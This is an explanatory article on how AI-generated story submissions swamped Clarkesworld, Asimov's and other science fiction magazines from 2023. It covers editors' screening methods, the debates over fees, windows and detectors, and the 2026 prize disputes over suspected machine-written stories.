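# Tobias Buckell on the 2023 flood of AI-generated stories and short fiction markets

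## What happened at Clarkesworld in February 2023, and what did it do to editors' work?

*Clarkesworld* is an online magazine of science fiction and fantasy that Neil Clarke founded in 2006 and still edits. In February 2023 he stopped accepting submissions because stories written wholly or mostly by chatbots such as ChatGPT were arriving faster than he could weed them out. Other science fiction and fantasy magazines had the same trouble, and the closure made news well outside the field. Tobias Buckell, a novelist who also teaches writing, is among the authors who have since spoken publicly about AI and fiction. Nearly all the figures for *Clarkesworld* come from Clarke, who programs its submission software and reads the suspect stories himself.

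### How the magazine buys stories

Anyone may send *Clarkesworld* a story, without an agent or an invitation. The field calls this practice open submissions, and a paying magazine that allows it all year is an always-open market. A writer only has to enter a name, an email address, a title and a word count, add a brief cover letter, attach the file and click a button (Burke, 2024, *AI Is Fueling a Science Fiction Scam That Hurts Publishers*). There is no fee. Science fiction editors hold to Yog's Law, the writer James D. Macdonald's maxim that money should flow toward the author.

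The unsolicited stories make up the slush pile, which grew by about 1,100 a month before the flood. First readers, or slush readers, help the editor go through the pile and send a small number on to a second round. In 2025, 179 of 14,805 stories got that far, or about one in 83 (Clarke, 2026, *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats*).

In early 2023 *Clarkesworld* paid 12 cents a word, so a 5,000-word story earned its author $600. Burke, who has sold fiction to the magazine, says such sales have never earned her close to the minimum wage for her hours. The same $600 is more attractive to someone who expects to produce the story in a few minutes.

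### From copied stories to the closure

Clarke had dealt with cheats for years. In *A Concerning Trend* (2023), his 15 February blog post about the flood, he traced the first rise in "spammy submissions" to the early days of the pandemic. At first people took a published story and changed the author's name. Later they disguised the copy with software that swaps words, with clumsy results. One submission from 2021 was a mangled version of Raymond F. Jones's "Human Error", which the magazine *If* had printed in April 1956. Such cases were infrequent, and Clarke usually caught them because somebody on his team knew the original or because he had learned to recognize the software's effect on sentences. He barred the culprits from submitting again, and some of them complained that they really needed the money.

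Plagiarism picked up again toward the end of 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November. Clarke told Quartz that he had amended the magazine's contracts that month to rule out generative AI. He noticed about 50 stories that seemed to be machine-generated in December, and roughly twice as many in January. On 13 February he asked Sheila Williams, the editor of *Asimov's Science Fiction*, whether she was seeing the same thing. In *CHAT GPT and Me* (*Asimov's Science Fiction*, 2024), Williams recalled answering, "Yes, yes, yes!"

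Two days later Clarke published his post. February was half over and had already brought more than double January's total. He wrote that he had no solution and that if the field could not find one, things would begin to break, starting with how quickly editors answer writers.

On Monday 20 February, more than 50 machine-written stories came in before noon, about as many as in all of December, and Clarke closed submissions. He told Kotaku's *AI Forgeries Are Messing With The Sci-Fi World* (2023) that he decided on the spur of the moment: he could play "whack-a-mole all day", or he could close and look after the people who had sent real work. He told Fox Business that in the previous ten years he had closed submissions only for software or server updates, and had kept them open after his heart attack in 2012. He announced the closure on Twitter: "Submissions are currently closed. It shouldn't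 be hard to guess why." By Thursday the tweet had nearly eight million views, and Clarke had spent days taking calls from reporters.

He could not keep submissions closed for long because the magazine has few purchased stories in reserve. He told MetaStellar that he would probably try to reopen within a month and fully expected to have to close again. Submissions were still closed on 8 March, when Marketplace's *What happens when robots write sci-fi?* (2023) appeared. Burke dates the reopening to mid-March, which makes the closure a little over three weeks long.

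### What the ban counts measure

The best public measure of the flood is a chart in Clarke's post showing how many people he banned each month. He updated it on the day he closed submissions. He gave no exact monthly figures with it, so journalists and readers estimated them from the bars, and their numbers differ a little. Marginal Revolution's *One path for science fiction submissions?* (2023) includes an estimate that a reader, Kevin Postlewaite, made from the first version of the chart. Fast Company Middle East's *A science fiction magazine closed submissions after being bombarded with stories* (2023) uses the second version. The *Guardian*, as quoted in Black Gate's *Flood of AI-Written Fiction Shuts Down Clarkesworld Submissions*, rounded more freely.

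| Period | Postlewaite, in Marginal Revolution | Fast Company Middle East | The *Guardian*, in Black Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month before the flood | under 20 | under 25 | about 10 |
| December 2022 | 50 | 50 | no figure |
| January 2023 | about 115 | just under 120 | 100 |
| February 2023 | nearly 350 by the 15th | over 500 by the 20th | over 500 by the 21st |

These gaps are trivial. The bigger problem is that several reports treated the chart, which counts bans, as a count of submissions or of machine-written stories. The bans include plagiarists, so the chart slightly overstates the chatbots' share. But it also understates that share by leaving out every story that Clarke suspected and rejected without being sure.

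Clarke wrote on 15 February that spam submissions resulting in bans had reached 38 percent for the month. A rough calculation supports this figure. At the normal rate of 1,100 submissions a month, the magazine would have received about 590 in the first 15 days. Adding some 350 bans brings the total to 940, of which the bans are 37 percent. By noon on the 20th, according to the interview in WKMS's *Sci-Fi magazine stops submissions after flood of AI generated stories* (2023), he had received 700 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones, so the share had risen to 42 percent. The legitimate stories had arrived at about 36 a day, close to the magazine's usual rate, so the machine-written ones were in addition to the normal volume.

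Kotaku reported the 38 percent as "over a third" of all submissions that year, which is too high. With January included, the same calculation gives a share closer to a fifth.

Clarke also told his Patreon supporters that machine-written stories would have outnumbered legitimate ones by the end of the month. This is harder to assess, because closing submissions ended the only count that could have tested it. Between 15 and 20 February the bans grew by perhaps 30 a day, and at that pace the month would have ended with about 750 bans against 1,000 real submissions. The forecast would have come true only if the rush of the last morning before he closed had continued. It may well have continued, since the count had more than doubled in January and then more than quadrupled in February.

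### Who sent the stories

In the Twitter thread from Clarkesworld (2023) that followed the closure, Clarke wrote that the senders came from outside the science fiction field and that "side hustle" experts had driven them to submit with claims of easy money. Many people on TikTok and YouTube make a living by recommending side hustles, which are ways to earn money on top of a main job. Clarke told BuzzFeed News that the advice was to put a prompt into ChatGPT and then send the text to a list of sites. *Clarkesworld* was on at least one such list. It paid better than most magazines and was always open to submissions. The other editors he consulted reported that high-profile, always-open markets suffered much more than those that paid less or took stories only for limited periods.

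He also found that most of the fakes came from three countries. He would not name them because he had legitimate authors in all three.

This explanation is inferred from the submissions, without testimony from the people who sent them, and Clarke introduced it to Marketplace with "as best as we can tell". But Williams reached the same conclusion from the submissions she received. The early cover letters read to her like job application letters. Later ones claimed long devotion to *Asimov's*, but she judged that the senders had never heard of the magazine until they came across some online guide to making money. Agreement between two editors reading different submissions is decent support for the explanation, though they were also in touch with each other.

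The scheme did not work. Clarke told NPR that he was never in danger of publishing one of these stories, and he has come to see the senders as partly victims. He told Burke that the real scammers are the self-appointed experts, who know that nobody makes money this way and who profit from views on their videos or from selling a course.

### Reading the pile

Even if none of the stories had a chance of being published, they did harm because somebody had to open each one to find that out.

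AI-generated stories were mostly easy to spot in 2023. Clarke could often tell on the first page, from odd words, strange constructions or a difference in rhythm. Chatbots spelled well but made mistakes that, in his experience, people do not make. Some stories shared a title, and many shared a plot, which he summarized for RealClearBooks' *Drowning in Slop* (2024). In it, the year is around 2250, Earth's environment is collapsing, and only three scientists can save it. Each scientist gets a paragraph of description. Then the problem is over, with no account of how they solved it, and everyone celebrates as at the end of *Star Wars*.

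That summary came later. During the flood, Clarke refused to publish the signs he relied on because the senders would read the list and adjust. Some of the patterns in his data, such as regional ones, would also cast suspicion on honest writers.

AI detectors, programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text, did not relieve Clarke of the job. He had tried all those he knew of and found them easy to evade. In OpenAI's own tests, its detector correctly identified only 26 percent of machine-written text. At that rate, it would have missed 370 of the 500 stories in February. Detectors also flag human writing as machine-written, and Clarke thought them biased because unfamiliar phrasing from authors whose first language is not English can trigger false alarms. He doubted that any short fiction magazine could afford to build a commercial detector into its submissions process, and he noticed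 that one company selling detectors also sold a tool to help authors escape detection.

So a person had to check each story. Suppose, as an illustration, that an editor spends five minutes on each machine-written story, enough to open the file, read a page or two, check the sender, and reject and ban. Five hundred stories then take 2,500 minutes, or about 42 hours, which is a full working week lost in less than three weeks. Clarke was probably quicker with the blatant cases, and at two minutes per story the total drops to about 17 hours.

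Editors cannot rush the doubtful cases. In February 2023 Clarke was already describing a second tier of stories, which were suspicious but not obviously machine-written, and he expected it to grow. He banned people only when he was certain, and he assumed he had already rejected several machine-written stories without recognizing them. He did not tell people he had banned them. In the comments under *A Concerning Trend*, he explained that he used to, but they took the notice as an invitation to discuss it.

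The flood of AI-generated stories also hurt editors' morale. Clarke told BuzzFeed News that he had begun "dreading opening the submissions system". Rebecca E. Treasure, an editor at *Apex Magazine*, told Burke that people come to short fiction out of love, and that senders who don't respect an editor's time make the work emotionally harder as well as longer.

### *Asimov's* and *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction*

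Williams, the only person who evaluates submissions at *Asimov's*, normally receives 700 to 750 stories a month and buys about six. In a *Verge* article shared on a mailing list as *AI-generated fiction is flooding literary magazines* (Pam, 2023), she recalled rejecting a story called "The Last Hope" in early January and thinking little of it. A couple of weeks later she received another story with the same title under a different author's name, and a few days after that a third. By late February she had more than 20.

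Her totals rose from 712 in December to 899 in January and 1,088 in February, 55 percent above her usual 700. She attributed nearly all of the increase to machine-written stories and called every one of them dreadful. She kept submissions open that month, reasoning that her numbers were lower than Clarke's. Proportionally, they were not much lower. The extra stories, about 390, made up 36 percent of her February total, compared with 42 percent for Clarke. At the same assumed five minutes each, they would have taken her 32 hours, and she had no slush readers to share the work.

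*Asimov's* closed for a few days toward the end of April so that Clarke, who also built its submission system, could upgrade the software to flag suspicious stories. Williams still looks at everything and decides herself. She has used a couple of online detectors to confirm her suspicions, but says their results do not always match each other or her own judgment.

Less is documented about *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction*, which Sheree Renée Thomas edited. Burke lists it and *Flash Fiction Online* among the magazines that the spam reached in early 2023, but gives no monthly totals for either. Thomas was in contact with the *New York Times* about the problem by 21 February, and she put the paper in touch with Williams.

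### The second queue

When Clarke reopened submissions in March 2023, he kept them free and open to anyone but changed how they were screened. According to his May 2025 blog post, his own program now checks each story on arrival and moves suspicious ones into a separate queue. Clarke reads that whole queue himself, assuming that any story in it may be there by mistake, and his slush readers never see it. If he is certain that a story is AI-generated or plagiarized, he bans the sender. If he is only 99 percent convinced, he rejects the story and flags the author for closer scrutiny next time. Stories the program misjudged return to the main pile after a delay of a few hours to a couple of weeks, and he has bought and published some of them.

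Clarke says the check was never meant to save time. In his account, the old process failed because too many of the submissions were junk: about two in five stories in February 2023 were machine-generated. With the junk kept separate, his team can concentrate on the rest, and the magazine has come through much worse surges than the one that forced it to close submissions. Clarke does the extra reading, which he calls substantial and accepts "begrudgingly" as necessary to keep submissions open.

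Submissions have also become harder to read quickly. The first waves were wholly generated stories from outside the United States. By 2025 Clarke was seeing more partly generated stories, and the United States had become the main source. Excluding those that ended in bans, submissions that year rose by roughly 130 a month, and so did the number he found suspicious.

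## What has Tobias Buckell said about machine-written fiction?

Very little is on record. Bluffton University in Ohio announced a public talk by Buckell on AI and fiction for February 2024, but no recording or report of it has turned up. No comment he made in 2023 on the *Clarkesworld* closure has turned up either. He may well have written one, and the archives of his blog and newsletter are the obvious places to look next. For now, his views on submission windows, new writers' access to paying magazines and editors' workloads are unknown.

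The talk, "Can Artificial Intelligence Write Decent Creative Fiction?", was scheduled for 4 p.m. on Friday 2 February in the university's spring Colloquium series, according to Bell's *Bluffton University instructor to speak on AI and creative writing* (2024). Bluffton Icon's *AI and creative writing to be explored at Bluffton Colloquium* (2024) gave the same details. Neither notice includes a summary, and his answer isn't clear from the title.

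The title is a question about the quality of machine-written fiction, whereas Clarke's immediate problem a year earlier was quantity. If Buckell's answer was no, that would not have helped editors much, since they have to open bad stories too, and a yes would have been worse for them because competent machine-written stories are harder to pick out. It is not known whether he discussed magazines at all.

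Buckell knows the short fiction field well, as both a writer and a teacher. Born in Grenada in 1979, he attended the Clarion Workshop for science fiction and fantasy writers in 1999. His first published story in the field was "Fish Merchant", in the March 2000 issue of *Science Fiction Age*, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Buckell, Tobias S*. Another story won a quarterly Writers of the Future contest, for new writers, the same year. He has since written more than a hundred works of fiction, some of them published in *Clarkesworld*. His collections include *Nascence: 17 Failed Stories and What They Taught Me* (2012). He began teaching in the Stonecoast creative writing program at the University of Southern Maine in 2019, and at Bluffton in 2021.

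None of this shows what he thinks about AI, and neither does his term as vice president of the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association (SFWA) from 2020 to 2022. That term ended before the flood and before the association's statement on AI, which Locus covered in *SFWA AI Statement* (2023).

In 2023 SFWA kept a web page of links to what its members had published on AI, with more than 60 entries by late August. The members did not all agree. Colt Leasure's piece was titled "I don't and won't let AI write my fiction for me", and Dusk Peterson's was titled "How I use AI when I edit my stories". Buckell is not on the list, but that is only weak evidence that he had published nothing on the subject, since the page featured pieces that members had chosen to share.

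## What happens to open submissions and new writers when machine-written stories arrive in bulk?

Buckell's answer is not on record, but editors who had to deal with the problem have explained their answers at length. They struggle because almost any measure that would keep machine-written stories out of a slush pile would also keep out some of the unknown writers it is meant for.

### Why well-paid, always-open magazines suffered most

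In February 2023 Clarke pointed out that websites and channels promoting "write for money" schemes focus on always-open markets with high rates per word. A video recommending such a magazine stays useful for months, whereas a magazine that opens for two weeks will usually have closed by the time somebody watches. Senders also lose almost nothing by trying a market that charges no submission fee.

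Suppose that generating and submitting a 4,000-word story takes $1 worth of effort. At 12 cents a word, the story would earn $480, so the sender will try if he believes his chance of a sale is better than 1 in 480. At a magazine paying one cent a word, it would earn only $40, so he would need to believe his chance was better than 1 in 40. *Clarkesworld* has since become more tempting, since The Grinder, a database of fiction markets, lists it at 14 cents a word, or $560 for the same story.

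A $3 reading fee would raise the sender's cost to $4, so at 12 cents a word he would need a 1 in 120 chance of a sale to break even. The fee may deter him less than that suggests, because he acts on the chance he believes he has. In 2023 people submitted even though the true chance was about zero. Williams buys about six of every 700 stories at *Asimov's*, or 1 in 117. A sender who expected those odds at *Clarkesworld*'s rates would still just about break even after paying the fee.

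An honest newcomer who submits to 20 magazines would pay $60 in fees. With a one-in-117 chance of acceptance, she would pay an average of $351 in fees per sale.

### Clarke's worry about newcomers

In a passage that Black Gate reprinted, Clarke worried that the flood would lead to "an increased number of barriers for new and international authors". He added, "Short fiction needs these people."

One possible barrier was to accept stories only from people who had submitted before. Clarke told MetaStellar that this would "effectively ban new authors", whom he called essential to the field's future. A magazine that buys only from known writers depends on somebody else to discover new ones. Andrew Liptak (2026), in *How Clarkesworld Magazine has endured for two decades*, gives a small example of what Clarke is protecting. Liptak began following the magazine as an aspiring writer and still usually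 sends it his finished stories first.

Clarke has also tried to attract stories from geographically isolated communities. According to Clarke's annual figures, *Clarkesworld* received submissions from 133 countries in 2025. The United States sent 60.5 percent of them, and the top ten countries together sent 86.3 percent. The other 123 countries sent about 2,000 stories, an average of 16 each, so a rule that puts off a dozen writers could end submissions from an entire country.

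### Fees, identity checks and the post

Many literary magazines charge writers around $3 to submit a story, and Burke found in 2024 that these magazines had generally escaped the flood of AI-generated stories. Vatner (2024), in *Managing Submissions in the Age of AI*, reported that Clarke also expects a fee would deter spam. Clarke refuses to charge one because even a few dollars can be too much for some of the writers he wants, and others have no credit card. He also fears that scammers would pay with stolen cards. He told Burke that even if he waived the fee for them, many authors would stop submitting because of Yog's Law, the principle that money should flow toward the writer.

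The argument that submission fees shut out poor writers seems stronger than the argument that fees break with custom, since literary magazines have charged for years and still find writers. In *On the Clarkesworld / ChatGPT Thing*, Mary Anne Mohanraj, founder of the online magazine *Strange Horizons*, applied the access argument even to a one-dollar fee, arguing that somebody choosing between medicine and food for their children has no dollar to spare, and that most writers need many submissions before they sell anything.

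Maria Korolov, the editor of MetaStellar, argued for a token fee of 50 cents or a dollar. She thought it would stop mass submissions, though not AI-assisted writing. She estimated that a dollar in the poorest countries is like $100 in the United States, so her solution was to waive the fee for anyone the magazine had already published. Newcomers could qualify with an unpaid essay, book review or reprint, which means writers who couldn't afford the fee would have to work for free first.

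Identity checks would make it harder for one person to submit under many names. Clarke looked at outside verification services and found them expensive and unavailable in some places, so using them would be "the same as banning entire countries". Korolov's magazine used a lighter check, requiring the email address on a submission to match the writer's PayPal account. She noted that PayPal works in more than 200 countries and that opening extra accounts takes some effort.

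But an identity check confirms who sent a story without showing who wrote it. The Americans who now send Clarke partly generated stories could presumably pass one.

Postal submission works like a fee, since writers have to buy paper and stamps and go to the post office. The few magazines that insist on it had also escaped the flood, according to Burke. Jason Sanford, a journalist who covers science fiction, told her that it locks out writers in developing countries, writers with little money and writers with certain disabilities. He expected younger writers to stay away too. The requirement has worked at magazines prepared to lose those writers, but Clarke called print submissions "not viable" for *Clarkesworld*.

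### Submission windows and private invitations

A submission window limits the weeks in which spam can arrive, and it makes a magazine a poor choice to recommend in videos about making money. Clarke told Vatner that short windows can deter fraudsters but also make some overseas writers less likely to contribute.

*Uncanny Magazine*, which pays 10 cents a word, received 2,800 stories between 25 August and 8 September 2025, about 187 a day. *Clarkesworld* averaged 41 a day that year, not counting submissions that led to bans. The *Uncanny* figure comes from *The Uncanny Valley*, an editorial by Michael Damian Thomas. The editorial doesn't state the year, which is inferred from its references to the magazine's twelfth year and the winner of a 2025 award. Thomas named AI as a big reason for the total, but said most of the submissions reflected the magazine's popularity. He didn't say how many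 were machine-written, so the total is weak evidence of the size of the flood.

A cap on the number of stories protects editors more reliably. Strange Horizons announced three submission windows for 2025, which would close at 1,000, 300 and 500 stories, with the last reserved for Indigenous authors. But under a cap, each machine-written story takes a place that a person could have had, and the places go to whoever submits first. The general window opened at 9 a.m. UTC, which is 2 a.m. in California.

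Editors can avoid the problem entirely by soliciting stories only from people they know. Wildman (2026), a publisher looking back on the three years since Clarke's post, described editors turning to "trusted pipelines", such as friends from their graduate writing programs, to reduce their risk and stay out of an arms race over detection. This protects editors well but shuts out writers without such connections. Wildman gave no figures for how many magazines have done it.

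### Detectors, bans and trust

AI detectors appear to let editors keep submissions open to everyone and reject only machine-written work. Mary Gannon, who runs the Community of Literary Magazines and Presses, suggested to Vatner that editors could test suspect work with tools costing from $8 to more than $20 a month. Jessica Bell of Vine Leaves Press became suspicious of a memoir submission when she found that its author had published more than ten books on Amazon in two months. She ran it through a detector, which confirmed her suspicion.

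Testing every submission is riskier. A detector that wrongly flagged one human-written story in a hundred would have flagged up to 148 of them at *Clarkesworld* in 2025. A 2023 Stanford study supported Clarke's concern that detectors are biased against second-language writers, but the evidence for that bias has since weakened. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) notes that the study predates Pangram, now widely considered the best detector, and that most studies of Pangram have found no false alarms on non-native English writing. The Authors Guild still warns against accusing a writer based on a detector's result alone.

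Clarke's filter avoids some of this danger because it only sorts stories into queues. He has found no sign that its mistakes affected his final decisions. But he has to keep changing it as the spam changes, and Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions* makes the fair point that nobody knows how well such filtering will keep working, or for how long.

Bans remove repeat offenders, but *Clarkesworld* had banned several thousand people by spring 2024 and the submissions kept increasing, which suggests that there are many new senders. A mistaken ban would be serious for a newcomer. Thomas's rules at *Uncanny* also allow bans, but he had not blocked anyone by late 2025 because the magazine does not use detectors. He said the warning in his guidelines had little or no effect.

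Romie Stott, an editor at *Strange Horizons*, would rather let some cheats through than block writers who belong there. Stott assumes that writers, including those with no publishing history, did the work they say they did. The magazine's AI policy statement includes no error rates and no promise of screening. This approach is easier for a magazine that can treat the loss of a fifty-dollar payment as minor. If a magazine paid $480 a story, a reputation for trusting writers would also attract dishonest submitters.

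### What followed

*Clarkesworld* and *Asimov's*, the magazines at the center of the 2023 flood, both survived it and reopened to submissions. *Clarkesworld* reached its twentieth anniversary in October 2026, with 241 issues published. According to Wildman, *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction* temporarily closed its online submissions a few months after *Clarkesworld* did.

Clarke's fear about international authors has not come true at his own magazine. The American share of submissions has stayed around 60 percent for several years, so there is no sign that writers in other countries have given up on it. But because the magazine refused to put up the barriers, its figures cannot show what happened to overseas writers at magazines that did.

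*Clarkesworld* used to hold short submission windows for stories in languages other than English, with what Clarke called very positive results, but the time he spends on AI has "temporarily derailed" them. Suspicious stories account for roughly the whole rise in submissions in 2025, so the number of apparently honest ones barely changed.

There is much less evidence about new writers. Clarke's figures for 2025 do not show how many of the writers he published were making their first sale, and I have found no such count for any other magazine. Steffen reported in *Diabolical Plots Lineup Announcement! (from July 2025 Window)* that his magazine received 1,797 stories, accepted 25 and disqualified seven, but he did not count first-time authors separately either. Without figures from before and after 2023, nobody can say whether newcomers now sell fewer stories.

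*Precarity and Solidarity* (2025), a survey of 137 professional fiction writers, found more pessimism than optimism on every question, including how easy it would be to get a publisher's attention. The survey took place in May 2024 and recruited through writers' online groups, so it records the mood of a particular group of writers and doesn't measure their actual access to publishers.

At least one small publisher, Bards and Sages, closed for good. It announced its closure in March 2024, after 22 years, and 404 Media reported that a flood of AI-generated submissions had been the "final straw". Small magazines already had many other problems. One writer in the survey said that Amazon's decision to end its magazine subscription service had cut their income, and that *The Dark* had lowered its rate from six cents a word to five. Wildman writes of a "flood of closures" after 2023, many of them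 indefinite, but names only the two best-known cases. No count has turned up of magazines that closed or shortened their submission windows because of machine-written stories.

### When editors can no longer tell

All these remedies were developed when machine-written stories were easy to recognize. In February 2023 Williams told the *New York Times* that an editor could tell such a story would be unreadable before finishing its first sentence. Thomas still found them "fairly obvious" in 2025, but this is weak evidence, because an editor who notices only the obvious ones will conclude that they all are.

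By the autumn of 2026, magazines had published some machine-written stories. In Apex Magazine's *Reality, Exhaustion, and AI*, published that October, editor-in-chief Lesley Conner wrote that the previous issue had included an AI story. In the few weeks before, several other publishers and magazines had admitted to publishing one or nearly doing so. In December, the editors of a small magazine apologized in The Martello Journal's *We Got Hosed* (2026) for publishing work they were "very confident" was machine-generated. They had looked into it after an anonymous tip. The contributor, who had recently won many awards, denied it, and the editors did not name the contributor because they did not consider themselves experts.

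This changes the incentive to submit, because in 2023 the scheme depended on people overestimating their chances. If a sender had one chance in 100 of earning $480, his $1 of effort would bring in $4.80 on average, and he would be right to keep going. Each success would also take one of the few places new writers compete for. Conner resents feeling that she must suspect every author until their story is "proven human". For the first time in 15 years of editing, she wondered whether the job was worth doing.

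### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

The most prominent dispute over a suspected machine-written story began in May 2026. The Commonwealth Short Story Prize, which takes unpublished fiction from across the Commonwealth, had named the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir its Caribbean winner for "The Serpent in the Grove". The literary magazine *Granta* published it with the other regional winners. According to Scroll.in, the researcher Nabeel S. Qureshi then identified passages he considered typical of ChatGPT. On 18 May Ethan Mollick, a University of Pennsylvania professor who studies AI, posted that the story appeared to be entirely AI-generated.

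Some of the evidence was stylistic, and readers objected to the dashes and to the habit of describing things as "not this, but that". Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) counted about 28 dashes in 3,385 words, or one every 121 words, which plenty of human writers would exceed. *Granta* put the story through the chatbot Claude, which concluded that a human had almost certainly not produced it unaided, but a chatbot's opinion of a text is also poor evidence.

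Pangram's result deserves more weight. The company tested every winner since 2012 and, as NDTV reported, flagged three stories besides Nazir's: two from 2026 and the overall winner from 2025. A Pangram researcher said that no earlier winner appeared to be AI-written. With five regional winners a year, that means about 65 stories from around the world produced no false alarms. If the software routinely mistook Caribbean or African prose for AI writing, it should have flagged some of them. Still, an error rate of a few percent could produce 65 clean results.

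Nazir insisted that the story was his own. He argued on LinkedIn that detectors give false positives on highly polished human prose. He also told the *Observer* that chronic health conditions prevent him from typing at a desk, so he dictates his work to speech-to-text software and does little editing with a keyboard.

The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, at first said it had to operate on trust until AI use could be reliably detected. It then spent a month reviewing the regional winners. Brittle Paper's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize Clears Regional Winners of AI Use* (2026) describes how the foundation discussed the writing process with each author, examined drafts, notes and time-stamped documents, and consulted the judges. On 22 June the foundation said it was satisfied that none of the winners had used AI to write their stories. Nazir went on to win the overall prize from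 7,806 entries, according to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026). *Granta* nevertheless ended its partnership with the prize.

The Foundation was reviewing its own judges' choice, so it had an interest in the answer. But it had also seen drafts, which bear directly on how someone wrote a story, while a detector analyzes only the finished text.

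A similar dispute followed in October over the Caine Prize for African Writing. *The Atlantic* reported that Pangram had flagged almost all of the winning story, by the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, and none of the previous 25 winners. He denied using AI. The prize's investigators examined his drafts and timestamps and established that he had worked on the story for 27 hours. Brittle Paper's *Caine Prize Confirms Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza as 2026 Winner After AI Review* (2026) reported that the investigators found "no evidence" of generative AI use.

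Caribbean writers have particular reason to worry about such accusations. The critic Lina Abushouk, quoted by Global Voices, argues that the conventions of "authentic" postcolonial prose are now so fixed that a language model can reproduce them convincingly. If she is right, a Trinidadian who writes in that tradition may sound like a chatbot without having used one. James O'Sullivan, another critic quoted there, expects public accusations to harm the very writers whose style happens to resemble a machine's. Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, adds that detectors are biased against speakers of "non-standard" English.

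The studies of Pangram are evidence against Kejera's point, at least for that detector, but they don't show which writers get checked. NPR found that the writers accused in the year's prize scandals were all nonwhite, and Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, called the bias racism.

Nazir and Kundizeza could defend themselves because they had already won. When Clarke suspects a newcomer's story, he rejects it without giving the writer a chance to respond. He says none of the suspicious stories he received in 2025 was good enough to reach the second round anyway. That defense is reasonable while the stories he suspects are bad, but it will weaken as machine-written fiction improves.
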